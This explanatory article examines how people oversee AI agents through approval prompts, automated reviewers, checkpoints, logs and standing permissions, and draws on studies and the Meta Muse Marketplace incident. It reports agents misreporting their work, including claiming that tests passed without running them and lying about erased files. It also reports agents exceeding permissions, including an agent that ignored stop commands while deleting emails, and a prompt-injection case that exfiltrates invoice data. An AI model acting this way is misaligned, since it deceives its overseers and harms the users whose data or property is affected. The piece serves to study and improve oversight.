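The Apollo Research figure was 12% before Anthropic strengthened the reviewer. The company had already seen some of the attacks in that test, but the improvement also held on a separate set it had not seen. In another outside test, none of 720 attempts to redirect the agent with planted instructions succeeded under auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without a reviewer, so that result is stronger evidence of the agents' own resistance than of the reviewer's effectiveness.

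Anthropic describes the switch to auto mode as arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems customers depend on. This advice fits the experiment only if the reviewer, unlike the testers, has time to read and few other prompts to answer.

Finally, the work in the study was coding. Programmers can often test a change before it takes effect and restore an earlier version if it fails. The patient can't test her appeal this way, and the study did not include a payment, a letter or a signature. The study is good evidence about frequent, similar, technical prompts, but for a single prompt before an unusual and important step, it is mainly a reason not to assume that the prompt works.

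### When a prompt is worth its cost

Whether to ask depends on what the question prevents and what it costs. Let p be the chance that a step is harmful, L the loss if a harmful step goes ahead, and d the share of harmful steps that the reviewer stops. Without a review the expected loss is p × L. With one, it falls to p × (1 − d) × L. The difference is the value of the review, so asking pays when

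p × d × L > c

where c is the cost of the interruption. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, name the computer scientist Eric Horvitz's models of expected utility as an earlier treatment of such single decisions.

Suppose, for illustration, that one step in a thousand is harmful and would cause a loss of $10,000. The values of d come from Anthropic's experiment.

| Reviewer | d | Value of one review |
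|---|---|---|
| Automated review | 0.89 | $8.90 |
| Average tester | 0.136 | $1.36 |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 0.05 | $0.50 |

If the user's time is worth $60 an hour, $1.36 covers about 80 seconds of attention and $0.50 covers 30 seconds. A prompt that someone dismisses in two seconds can still pass this test, because two seconds cost only about 3 cents. If only one step in 100,000 is harmful, the tired reviewer's prompt is worth half a cent, which is less than the cost of those two seconds.

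Asking a person is worth even less when a model has already reviewed the step. In the experiment, people stopped 6 of 1,053 commands that the model had allowed. With the same p and L, their extra review is worth about 6 cents a prompt. If the possible loss is $1 million, it is worth about $5.70. A careful reader who caught half of what the model missed would raise that to about $55. Personal review makes most sense where the possible loss is large and the person will actually read the prompt.

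The formula treats d as fixed, but each additional prompt may reduce the attention left for later ones. In a session of 100 steps with the same average risk, 10 steps might carry 80% of the risk. If the person has to approve all 100 steps, and stops 17% of harmful steps in the first half and 5% in the second, the prompts prevent an expected loss of about $110. If the person has to approve only the 10 risky steps and still stops 17% of the harmful ones, the prompts prevent about $136 with a tenth of the interruptions. This requires the product to identify the risky steps. Irreversibility is a usable first guide because irreversible steps seem to be rare.

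In the patient's errand, the $25 fee barely justifies a prompt on financial grounds. Even if one such payment in a hundred were wrong and she caught every mistake, the prompt would be worth only 25 cents. Asking her before submitting the appeal is worth $200 if the treatment costs $20,000, the appeal has a 2% chance of containing a fatal mistake and she would catch half of these mistakes. The fee prompt is worth almost nothing as a check on the wrong deadline in the earlier example, however large the claim, because d is close to zero for that error.

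The formula also leaves out reasons for asking other than catching errors. The patient has to sign the external review form herself even if the agent never makes a mistake, and she may want to decide whether her medical records go to a stranger.

### When to ask in a long task

An early mistake can ruin all the steps that follow, so the best time for a check depends on the whole task. Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people supervise agents that booked trips, filled shopping carts and edited images. Seven disliked checking only at the end. When the result looked wrong, people usually went back through the agent's steps to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the later steps.

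The researchers turned this sequence into a model that chooses checkpoints to minimise the total time. Each step has its own chance of being correct, and after one error all later steps count as wrong until someone corrects it. If the user has verified everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j, the expected time is the sum of three parts:

- the time to confirm step j;
- the chance that all the steps since i are correct, multiplied by the shortest expected time from j to the end;
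- for each step m where the first error might be, the chance that it is there, multiplied by the time to find it, correct it, redo steps m to j and finish the task.

A computer finds the best schedule of checks by working backwards from the last step. In one five-step example, the steps have success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and confirming, inspecting and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Once the user has verified the first step, the best schedule has checks after the second, third and fifth. Checks become less frequent when the agent is more reliable and more frequent when mistakes take longer to correct.

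To test the model, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise simulated agents in three tasks: shopping in 8 steps, image editing in 12 and a cooking game in 16. Each participant did every task both with checks along the way and with a single check at the end. Checks along the way cut the average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. People confirmed more often, but each confirmation took 38% less time because there was less to look through. Of the participants, 81% preferred checks along the way and 15% preferred a single check at the end.

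The time savings came almost entirely from early errors. The checks cut the time by about 29% when the error was near the start and by about 2% when it was in the middle, but added 4.5% when it was near the end.

The 13.54% would probably be smaller with today's agents. The researchers set the checkpoints for agents that get 87.5% to 93% of their steps right, and such agents have only about a one-in-three chance of finishing each of the three tasks without an error. Six of every seven trials contained a mistake, and the tasks had clear right and wrong results. The experiment supports a few well-placed checks over one final check, but it provides little evidence about constant prompting because it did not compare the schedule with a prompt at every step.

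The model accounts only for time and assumes that the agent can redo any step. That assumption holds for a shopping cart but not for a letter the insurer has already received. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could add mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. For the appeal, this supports checking the decisive claims before the agent drafts anything, with a second check just before submission.

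## Explanations and logs: experiments on what a reviewer is shown

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile a company's supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the outside auditor. Partway through, the agent reads instructions planted in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent is allowed to send email, and the file name looks harmless. If the user says yes, the auditor receives the raw invoice rows, which the user had ruled out sending.

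Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, use this example to distinguish local from cumulative violations. A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself, while a cumulative one becomes visible only when someone connects the request to earlier steps. An approval prompt that shows only the next step can't reveal a cumulative violation, because the problem is where the file's contents came from. The agent's own description may not reveal it either, since the instructions that led the agent to copy the rows could also affect how it describes the file. Even an agent that nobody has manipulated might just call the file "the report for the auditor".

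### Four ways to show the same request

To find out what a reviewer needs to see, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer approved or refused 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions, for a total of 960 decisions. The interfaces were:

- a short description of the action;
- the exact details, such as the file and the recipient;
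- a chronological log, which adds the user's original instructions and every recorded event in order;
- a consequence view, which contains the same facts as the log but organises them around the effect of the pending step.

In the invoice case, the consequence view shows that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. It doesn't label this a violation. The chronological log also shows that the agent selected raw rows, but the reader has to find that entry and connect it to the email.

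| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence view | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The effect of organising it differently is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence view than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

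Even with the short description, the volunteers stopped 45% of unsafe requests, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6%. But reviewing was the volunteers' only job, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. At work, where unsafe requests are rare, people would probably catch a smaller share with any of the four interfaces.

The small fall in legitimate approvals also matters more when violations are rare. Suppose again that one step in a thousand is harmful and would cause a loss of $10,000, and that the study's rates hold. Replacing the short description with the consequence view would prevent an expected loss of about $3.08 per request, and the extra 17 seconds would cost about 28 cents at $60 an hour. But reviewers would also refuse about six more of every hundred legitimate requests. If each wrong refusal costs more than about $48 in delay and rework, the consequence view costs more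 than it saves.

Hossain and colleagues based the consequence view on four design principles:

1. Repeat the user's restriction word for word, so that the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
2. Show the exact tool, file and recipient from the system's record, and check again if any of them changes after approval.
3. State the combined effect of the pending step and the earlier steps that matter to it.
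4. Link every claim to the events behind it, and show missing evidence as missing.

These principles require software that tracks which files the agent made from which others. In a separate test without human reviewers, the researchers' monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations. When they removed the links between files, it detected 60% of cumulative violations, down from 86%.

The monitor can also block a step without asking anyone. For one agent, blocking cut the number of attacks that caused a forbidden effect from 52 of 120 to 6, and the number of legitimate tasks completed from 104 of 120 to 100. When records were incomplete, blocking every unclear step reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 77%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unclear cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. That seems a better use of a reviewer's half-minute than reviewing a case the software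 can already decide.

### Faster checking and false confidence

A clear summary can also make people trust a wrong result. Hossain and colleagues did not test incorrect summaries, but *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in three user studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. As it works, it displays a trace that combines a plan, descriptions of each action, summaries and screenshots.

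In the initial study, participants used the ordinary trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed a trace that listed three items in a shopping cart when the browser showed two.

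The researchers then tried different summaries of finished tasks. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the gap only roughly indicates how much the design mattered. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

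For the final study, the researchers built the checklist into the trace and linked each item to its evidence. Participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average with this new version, compared with 271 with the ordinary trace. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 77.1% with the new version and 72.9% with the ordinary trace. But participants who missed an error were more confident with the new version, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The study had 12 participants, so all of these differences are imprecise.

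In the study by Hossain and colleagues, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the consequence view than with the log. One possible reason is that the checklist showed a green tick whenever the agent recorded in its trace that it had met a requirement, even if it had not, while the consequence view used system records and showed no verdict. Neither study tested this explanation, but a product should at least avoid putting a tick next to something that only the agent has confirmed.

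### The agent's account and the system's record

Many users see only the agent's closing message. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with the system's record of actions in 5,115 real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and on average the closing message mentioned about one in eleven. That alone isn't a fault, because a summary has to leave things out.

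Claims that the record doesn't support are a bigger problem. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but the record showed that it had only searched the test files and never run them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand 99 claims that simple matching rules could not settle, and found support in the record for 36. An AI model found support for 66 of the same claims, so a second model that checks an agent's report may accept claims it should reject. Because the sample consisted of difficult claims, the 36% figure doesn't apply to reports in general. The researchers also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work it had done.

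*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found similar failures in 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could allow this. Among cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, acknowledged the harm in 21% and made false statements about it in 11%. One agent reported no problems right after erasing a file.

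In 31 of the 290 reports, approval prompts contributed to the failure because they showed a command instead of its effect on files. Wu and colleagues tested the same weakness in automated review. People tend to publish dramatic failures, so this proportion doesn't describe ordinary use. But the cases show that a completely accurate prompt can still give the user no basis for a decision.

Some important choices never appear in a prompt. In *Atlas* (2026), a study of researchers who delegate long tasks, one participant discovered by accident that an agent had set a sampling limit of 20 instead of 2,000. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether AI models can find such choices. In one example, the agent replaces an exact comparison of answers with a looser measure of similarity. The existing software tests still pass, even though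 the score now means something different.

One part of the benchmark uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The models are given only what happened before the objection. With the ordinary log, eight models identified at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. With the evidence grouped by task and activity, the range rose to 37% to 61%. For three of the models, the average with the ordinary log fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third.

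Sun and colleagues also added their monitor to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five with the monitor and in none without it. In one task, checks of an online service had passed only because they reused stored responses, so nobody had tested the live connection. These selected cases don't show how often the monitor would miss a problem or raise a false alarm.

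An agent's explanation is useful here if it lists choices the user might have made differently. In the insurance appeal, the agent might leave out an unfavourable test result because it weakens the argument. No approval prompt would cover that decision, but a short list of omissions would let the patient or her doctor question it. The system's record would show whether the agent had opened other results it didn't list.

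### What a useful log contains

The person approving a step needs a shorter log than the person investigating it later. The approver has perhaps half a minute and needs only the restriction, the exact action and the relevant history. An investigator can't know in advance which details will matter, so *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends recording the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and other supporting software, and keeping the records longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe.

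People affected by an agent's actions may need a record too. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026), these people may need to know only what the agent did that involved them, on whose authority, which organisation is responsible and how to get a correction. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, 37 clearly described monitoring traces, but only two clearly described recovery and only one clearly described a way to challenge an action. Developers may have unpublished procedures, but affected people can't easily use them.

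A log of a confirmation should connect what the system showed, who approved it and what then ran. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates why with an invented firm that says a person approves every external email. Its agent sends a document to a press address after someone clicks "confirm" in the chat. The firm's policy requires an approval that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The server that stores approvals has no such entry, so the click shows only that someone using a particular account confirmed something.

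In the invoice case, an approval tied to the exact file would prove that the user approved this version of report.csv, but not that the screen showed where the rows came from. The log therefore also needs to include the contents of the approval screen, though Zhao notes that no record can establish what the approver understood.

A log with these purposes would contain at least the following:

| Record | What it allows someone to check |
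|---|---|
| The user's instructions and restrictions, word for word | Whether a step overreached |
| Each action with its exact details and result | What actually ran |
| The origin of each file the agent created | Which data the agent sent out |
| The contents of each approval screen | What the approver could have known |
| The approver, the time and the exact action approved | Whether the approval covers what ran |
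| Blocked and refused actions | Whether the controls worked |
| A matching record from another system | Whether the log is missing anything |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) would also log the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. This can help an investigator, but the log should label it as the agent's own account.

Who can change the log also matters. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that malicious add-ons can overwrite. A digital signature can reveal changes to existing entries but not actions that were never recorded. In Zhao's example, the agent's signed log lists three emails, but the mail server's own record lists four. Zhao also cites an experiment in which a tamper-evident log inside the agent's software exposed none of 28 omissions and fabrications,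 while a log outside it exposed all 28. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging but doesn't specify which records would settle a particular dispute.

### Privacy

A detailed log creates another copy of the user's private information. *Soei* (2026), which proposes a system for recording the work of coding agents, examined one developer's raw logs and found strings resembling passwords or access keys in 16 of 45 sessions. The agents had repeated secrets in their messages and in commands. The paper found no such strings in the new log, whose records were filtered before storage.

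Filtering personal details out of a log before sharing it may make faults harder to repair and still leave people identifiable. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated 240 runs of software that handles customer records, 210 of them with a fault, such as returning the wrong customer's data. With the full logs, a repair program corrected all 210 faulty runs. After a standard filter had removed email addresses and similar patterns, the program corrected only 140. The filter also missed identifiers in encoded text, so an attacker could still single out the requested customer in 225 of the 240 runs.

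Replacing the data with comparisons worked better. For example, the log might show that none of the returned records belonged to the requested customer, without naming anyone. The program again corrected all 210 runs, and the same attack identified nobody. An attacker who knew how many records each customer had could still identify the requested customer in 97 of the 240 runs, until the researchers removed certain counts. For the patient, a similar log could show that an attachment included pages unrelated to her claim without storing those pages.

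### When a log is enough

A log can be the only control on a step if its effects are reversible and someone will notice a problem before it spreads. Searching public pages and preparing a draft usually meet these conditions. Software can make more steps reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them, so even a deletion can be undone. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions.

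Even reading can be unsafe, because nobody can undo the disclosure once an agent has read a password. The file system can therefore ask the user before opening a sensitive file. Among the damage reports with a known outcome, 40% involved harm that was at least partly permanent, and a log might have shown what was missing but would not have restored it.

Telling the user afterwards has the same limit. In one test in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, an agent made an irreversible cancellation although a second record also matched the request. It mentioned the other record in its final message in 63% of the runs in which it acted, but by then the cancellation had gone through. A notice could still have helped when actions were reversible, but 11 of the 12 agents that acted gave one in at most half of their runs. The system should therefore send the notice itself, along with a way to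 undo the step.

In the appeal, a log is enough while the agent collects papers and writes a draft. Before it sends medical records to the insurer, the patient needs to see which pages are attached and where they came from, because she can't take back what the insurer has read.

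## Standing permissions: Meta's Muse and rules set in advance

A standing permission spares the user repeated prompts, but the user has to give it before knowing which steps it will cover.

Muse, a personal agent that Meta (2026) launched in September, depends on standing permissions. It can send emails, book travel and negotiate for its user, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Meta said that Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. A separate agent called the Sentinel has to approve everything Muse sends to the internet. According to SiliconANGLE, the Sentinel asks the user only if it finds no existing policy that authorises the step, so the user gets no prompt for steps that a standing permission covers.

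### A keyboard sale in Toronto

Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle his listings on Facebook Marketplace as an experiment. One of them was a Logitech keyboard for CA$15. Robb's screenshots, which NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* goes through, and his own account give this sequence:

1. Muse accepted a buyer's offer and gave him Robb's home address for the pickup.
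2. The buyer said he would come that night between 8 and 10 pm.
3. He reached the building at about 9:15, waited and sent several messages.
4. At 9:27 an automatic reply from Robb's account told him "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not available.
5. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.
6. Muse sent the buyer an apology from Robb's account and told Robb what had happened.

Robb published the screenshots on September 27 and said that he had not approved the arrangement. *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, reports that he later learned Muse had shared his pickup address because of "always allow" permissions. He had granted them when he first gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile, which contained the address.

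SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, an article on a Czech technology site, adds that Robb found this out by going through the records with Meta's team. Muse had let him choose between one-time and permanent permission to message buyers, and he chose permanent. The message template included the address, which he had entered himself. He still expected Muse to ask him before accepting a particular offer.

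Meta has confirmed much less than this. It told the Associated Press that the agent had made an error, but apparently over another item, for which Muse had suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum price. According to SMARTmania, Meta also said that its review found no breach of its privacy rules. The account of how the permission led to the pickup comes from Robb, as does the claim that Meta promised to explain the permission more clearly.

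### What "always allow" covered

Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* describes a gap between permission for a task and approval of an action, since a user can let an agent run a conversation without approving every decision in it. Robb made a slightly different mistake by approving a type of action, sending messages. But a seller on Marketplace does almost everything by message, from answering a question about the keyboard to accepting an offer or giving out a home address. A rule attached to the messaging tool treats all these messages alike, so the Sentinel may have worked as Meta designed it.

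The false "Yep I'm here!" is a separate failure, because no permission from Robb could have made it true. Asking Robb first might have stopped it, but he was not there to answer. The product could instead bar the agent from stating where its user is unless the user has just confirmed it. Muse suggested something similar in a message to Robb, quoted in TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*, when it proposed to stop the automatic replies from claiming he was home if it could not verify that.

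Robb then told Muse not to agree to a pickup without checking with him, and Muse accepted the rule. But models do not always follow such instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. The $100 error on Robb's other item looks like the same kind of failure, since he had given Muse a minimum price.

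Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) describes the rules as of November. Purchases need approval every time. For other tasks, users can let Muse take steps without asking and choose how long that permission lasts. A time limit helps when someone grants a permission and forgets about it, but it would hardly have helped Robb, whose sale went wrong within a day. Users can also withdraw a permission, although Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that there is "no taking back" data an agent has already seen.

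### People who never agreed to an agent

The buyer had given no permission. He drove 30 minutes to the building, and the chat gave him no reliable way to tell which messages came from a person. Robb proposed labelling the automatic replies "Sent By Muse". This would be a simple form of explanation for the person affected, who could then decide how much to trust a message saying that someone is home. Robb and the buyer later settled things, and the buyer came back and bought something else. Robb pointed out that the outcome could have been far worse if a stranger had turned up at the home of someone more vulnerable.

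A standing permission to read can also affect people who never use the agent. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told the Associated Press that an agent reading a user's inbox also reads what friends and family wrote, even if they never agreed to it. Meta says it does not link such information to any Meta account or store it in a way that reasonably lets Meta identify whom it concerns. The senders still can't keep the agent from reading their messages.

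It can even be unclear whether the user gave permission. Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, reported that Muse had monitored notifications on his Mac, including messages, although he had not given it access. Meta replied that users have to turn on both an Apple security setting and a Messages connection in Muse. Apple has since announced new controls for agents on its computers. TechRadar's *‘Privacy must be built into consumer-facing agentic products’* reports that Britain's data regulator told Meta before the launch that users and "the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. Meta agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting.

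### Three permission designs in one simulated day

Robb's case suggests that people should write more careful rules. Yan tested whether ordinary users are better protected when they write their own rules in advance. In August 2026, 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 steps. Eleven steps were part of tasks the participants had assigned, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

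One group had to allow or deny every step. A second group used automated review, in which a model approved some steps and passed the rest to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five harmless steps, such as searching the inbox for trip confirmations, fell outside these types and ran automatically for this group.

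| | Approval of every step | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, the people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every step (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time over a single day. Yan expects the savings to grow with longer use, since users write the rules only once.

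The 53.9% for automated review can't be compared with the 89% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's reviewing model stopped by itself. Yan's reviewing model made one fixed decision for each step before the study began. It referred all seven overreach steps to the participants and blocked nothing itself, so people did all the blocking in that group too. Yan's result shows that the model sorted the steps well, because the eight prompts it removed were all for steps the user had asked for.

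### Why the rules stopped less

The 35 people in the third group wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four types. In most cases, therefore, people did not decide in advance whether the agent could act.

With seven overreach steps each, the group faced 245 in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to a prompt, and people approved 133 of them and denied 66. The share blocked is therefore

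(31 + 66) / 245 ≈ 39.6%

People who had to approve every step denied about 60% of the overreach. If the rule writers had denied their 199 prompts at that rate, they would have stopped about 119 of them, and the total blocked would have been

(31 + 119) / 245 ≈ 61%

That would have slightly exceeded the result for approving every step. So the whole shortfall comes from how people answered the prompts, and the 15 steps that ran automatically matter little. The pattern held for each of the seven steps. The table shows how often people said yes when the agent asked.

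| Overreach step | Approval of every step | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
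| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Some of these approvals may not be mistakes. Yan counts a step as overreach if the task did not call for it, but someone offered $12 travel insurance may decide that she wants it. Nearly everyone was happy for the agent to call the airport, but without that call the approval rates are still 32%, 40% and 61%. People also approved steps they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, participants judged two examples of each type of action. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule later prompted someone to approve an overreach step that matched an example they had answered with "never". People approved 24 of these steps.

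It is unclear why the rule writers said yes more often. Fatigue is an unlikely reason, because the people who answered all 18 prompts blocked the most. Selection could explain part of the high approval rate, since those who most disliked a type of action could choose "never" and then saw no prompts for it. But the 39.6% already includes everything the "never" rules blocked, so selection can't explain why the group blocked less overall. Perhaps people who had just set a rule felt they had already taken precautions and treated the prompt as a sign that the rule was working, though the experiment can't test this.

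Another weakness is that, after the first 100 submissions from randomly assigned participants, Yan recruited more people for the rules group alone. Among only the randomised participants, 16 of whom wrote rules, the gap between the rules group and the group that approved every step was 25.0 points, so the later recruitment did not create the result. The day was a simulation of about 11 minutes with no real money or messages, and people may guard their own bank records more closely. They might also use "allow" and "never" more often if the types of action were narrower.

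All three groups reported feeling highly in control of the agent, with no reliable difference between them, yet one design let through about 1.4 more overreach steps per person than another. A company that judged the permission screens by whether users felt in control would have missed the extra overreach.

### Choosing between "allow", "ask" and "never"

"Ask" looks like the cautious middle option, but how much it protects depends on how the person answers. Suppose a share q of the steps of some type are overreach, each doing harm h, and the rest are useful, each worth u. A person who is asked approves all the useful steps and stops a share d of the overreach, and each prompt costs c in time and attention. The average value of a step under each rule is then:

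- allow: (1 − q)u − qh
- ask: (1 − q)u − q(1 − d)h − c
- never: 0

"Ask" is better than "allow" when qdh > c, the same test as for a single prompt. It is better than "never" when (1 − q)u > q(1 − d)h + c.

The day in Yan's experiment included one requested purchase, the airport ride, and two that were overreach, so q is 2/3 for spending. The rule writers who received prompts denied 24 of 62 unwanted purchases, so d is about 0.39. If the burden of the prompt is negligible, "ask" is better than "never" only if the value of the airport ride is more than about 1.2 times the harm of an unwanted purchase. Overreach is presumably much rarer in everyday use. If it makes up one purchase in a hundred, "never" is better only if the harm of an unwanted purchase is more than about 160 times the value of a useful one.

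"Never" therefore suits actions that could do great harm or that the agent rarely needs. In the experiment, both steps that read private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked nothing useful. The 35 people couldn't know this in advance, and 23 of them chose "ask" for private information, while only 10 chose "never". If all 35 had chosen "never", the group would have blocked 54% of all overreach instead of 40%. In the other three types, where useful steps were mixed with overreach, "never" rules blocked 11 steps that the users had requested.

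A product's designers know more about typical tasks than a new user does, so they could make "never" the default for private records and let the user lift it for a task that needs those records.

### The rules that come with the product

OpenAI released Operator, a browser agent, in January 2025. OpenAI said in its announcement, quoted in Futurism's *OpenAI's Agent Has a Problem*, that Operator should ask for approval before "any significant action", such as submitting an order or sending an email. Operator also handed control back to the user to enter usernames and passwords. Futurism objected that having to keep checking an agent undercuts the point of using one.

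The agents of September 2026 work for longer and in more places than earlier ones. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* says that dots work in the background and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. They start with built-in rules on when to act and when to ask, and users can add rules about which actions need approval. In OpenAI's example, a dot found that a tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, prepared the invoice and sent it after the tester approved.

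| Agent | Runs without asking | Asks first | Unavailable or left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (January 2025) | Ordinary clicking and typing on websites | Significant actions such as orders and emails | Entering usernames and passwords |
| Muse (November 2026) | Searching, comparing and planning, plus steps the user has allowed in advance | Every purchase, and emails unless the user has allowed them | Using services the user has not connected, and seeing stored passwords |
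| Dots (September 2026) | Background research in connected apps | Actions that the built-in rules or the user's own rules reserve | Sending messages, changing content or controlling a computer during background research |

The restriction on background research is the strongest of these rules against unwanted action. During such research a dot has only read-only tools, so it cannot send a message even if it misjudges what the user wants. This restriction suits background work because the user is least likely to be watching then. A dot under the same restriction could have collected Robb's offers overnight and left him to accept one in the morning. But the restriction covers only this feature, and it does not protect the privacy of the people whose messages the dot reads.

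Purchases have the strictest confirmation rules. Muse prompts the user every time, and ChatGPT Wallet requires the user's approval and a biometric check. Messages have weaker protection, although in Robb's sale the damage came from messages about an item worth CA$15. The user can see the price before a purchase, but the harm a message can do depends on its content and recipient. This makes messages harder to regulate, but it is a poor reason to let one permission cover all of them.

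### Rules by type of action

*Assistant or Actor?* offers some evidence on which steps people want to decide themselves. In that study, 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech each used OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, for five everyday tasks. They rated their trust and their wish for the agent to ask before acting on scales from 1 to 5. The tasks were:

- finding a tuition deadline among mixed documents;
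- writing and sending an email to a professor;
- comparing three internship offers;
- planning a two-day schedule;
- checking which version of an assignment to submit.

The email produced the sharpest drop in trust, to 3.10, and the strongest wish for approval, at 4.65. Choosing the wrong version of an assignment did not produce the same reaction, although it could have done more harm; the students could check the agent's choice before submitting anything. *Assistant or Actor?* attributes the drop in trust to the email being both irreversible and visible to someone else. The students also regretted that the agent went further than they would have authorised, even when they rated the result as a success. The study calls this delegation regret, and it appeared consistently when the agent acted without showing them a preview.

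The sample is small, and only one task involved contacting another person, so the study can't separate the effects of irreversibility and visibility. The email was also sent from a test account. But the students' ratings are evidence against setting a single level of trust for the whole agent, because they were content to let the same agent find files and plan their schedules without supervision.

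Wanting to be asked does not make people good at stopping bad steps, as Yan's participants showed. An email preview can still be useful, because the user can correct the wording or decide it is a bad time to write. This benefit is separate from how much overreach the prompt prevents, and it is greater for a letter to a professor than for a routine reply about a keyboard.

Rules by type of action have to depend on what a step does, which can't be determined from the tool alone. Yan built a program that reads a tool's name, description and input format and assigns the tool to types of action, such as sending or deleting. In a simulation, a "never" rule based on these labels failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. The program also ignores the content of each request, so it would treat a message that gives away an address like any other message.

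For Robb's sale, better rules could have looked like this:

| Content of the message | Rule |
|---|---|
| Answers about the keyboard's condition | Allow |
| Accepting an offer | Allow at or above a minimum price, otherwise ask |
| Agreeing a time and giving the address | Ask |
| Saying that the seller is at home | Never, unless he has just confirmed it |

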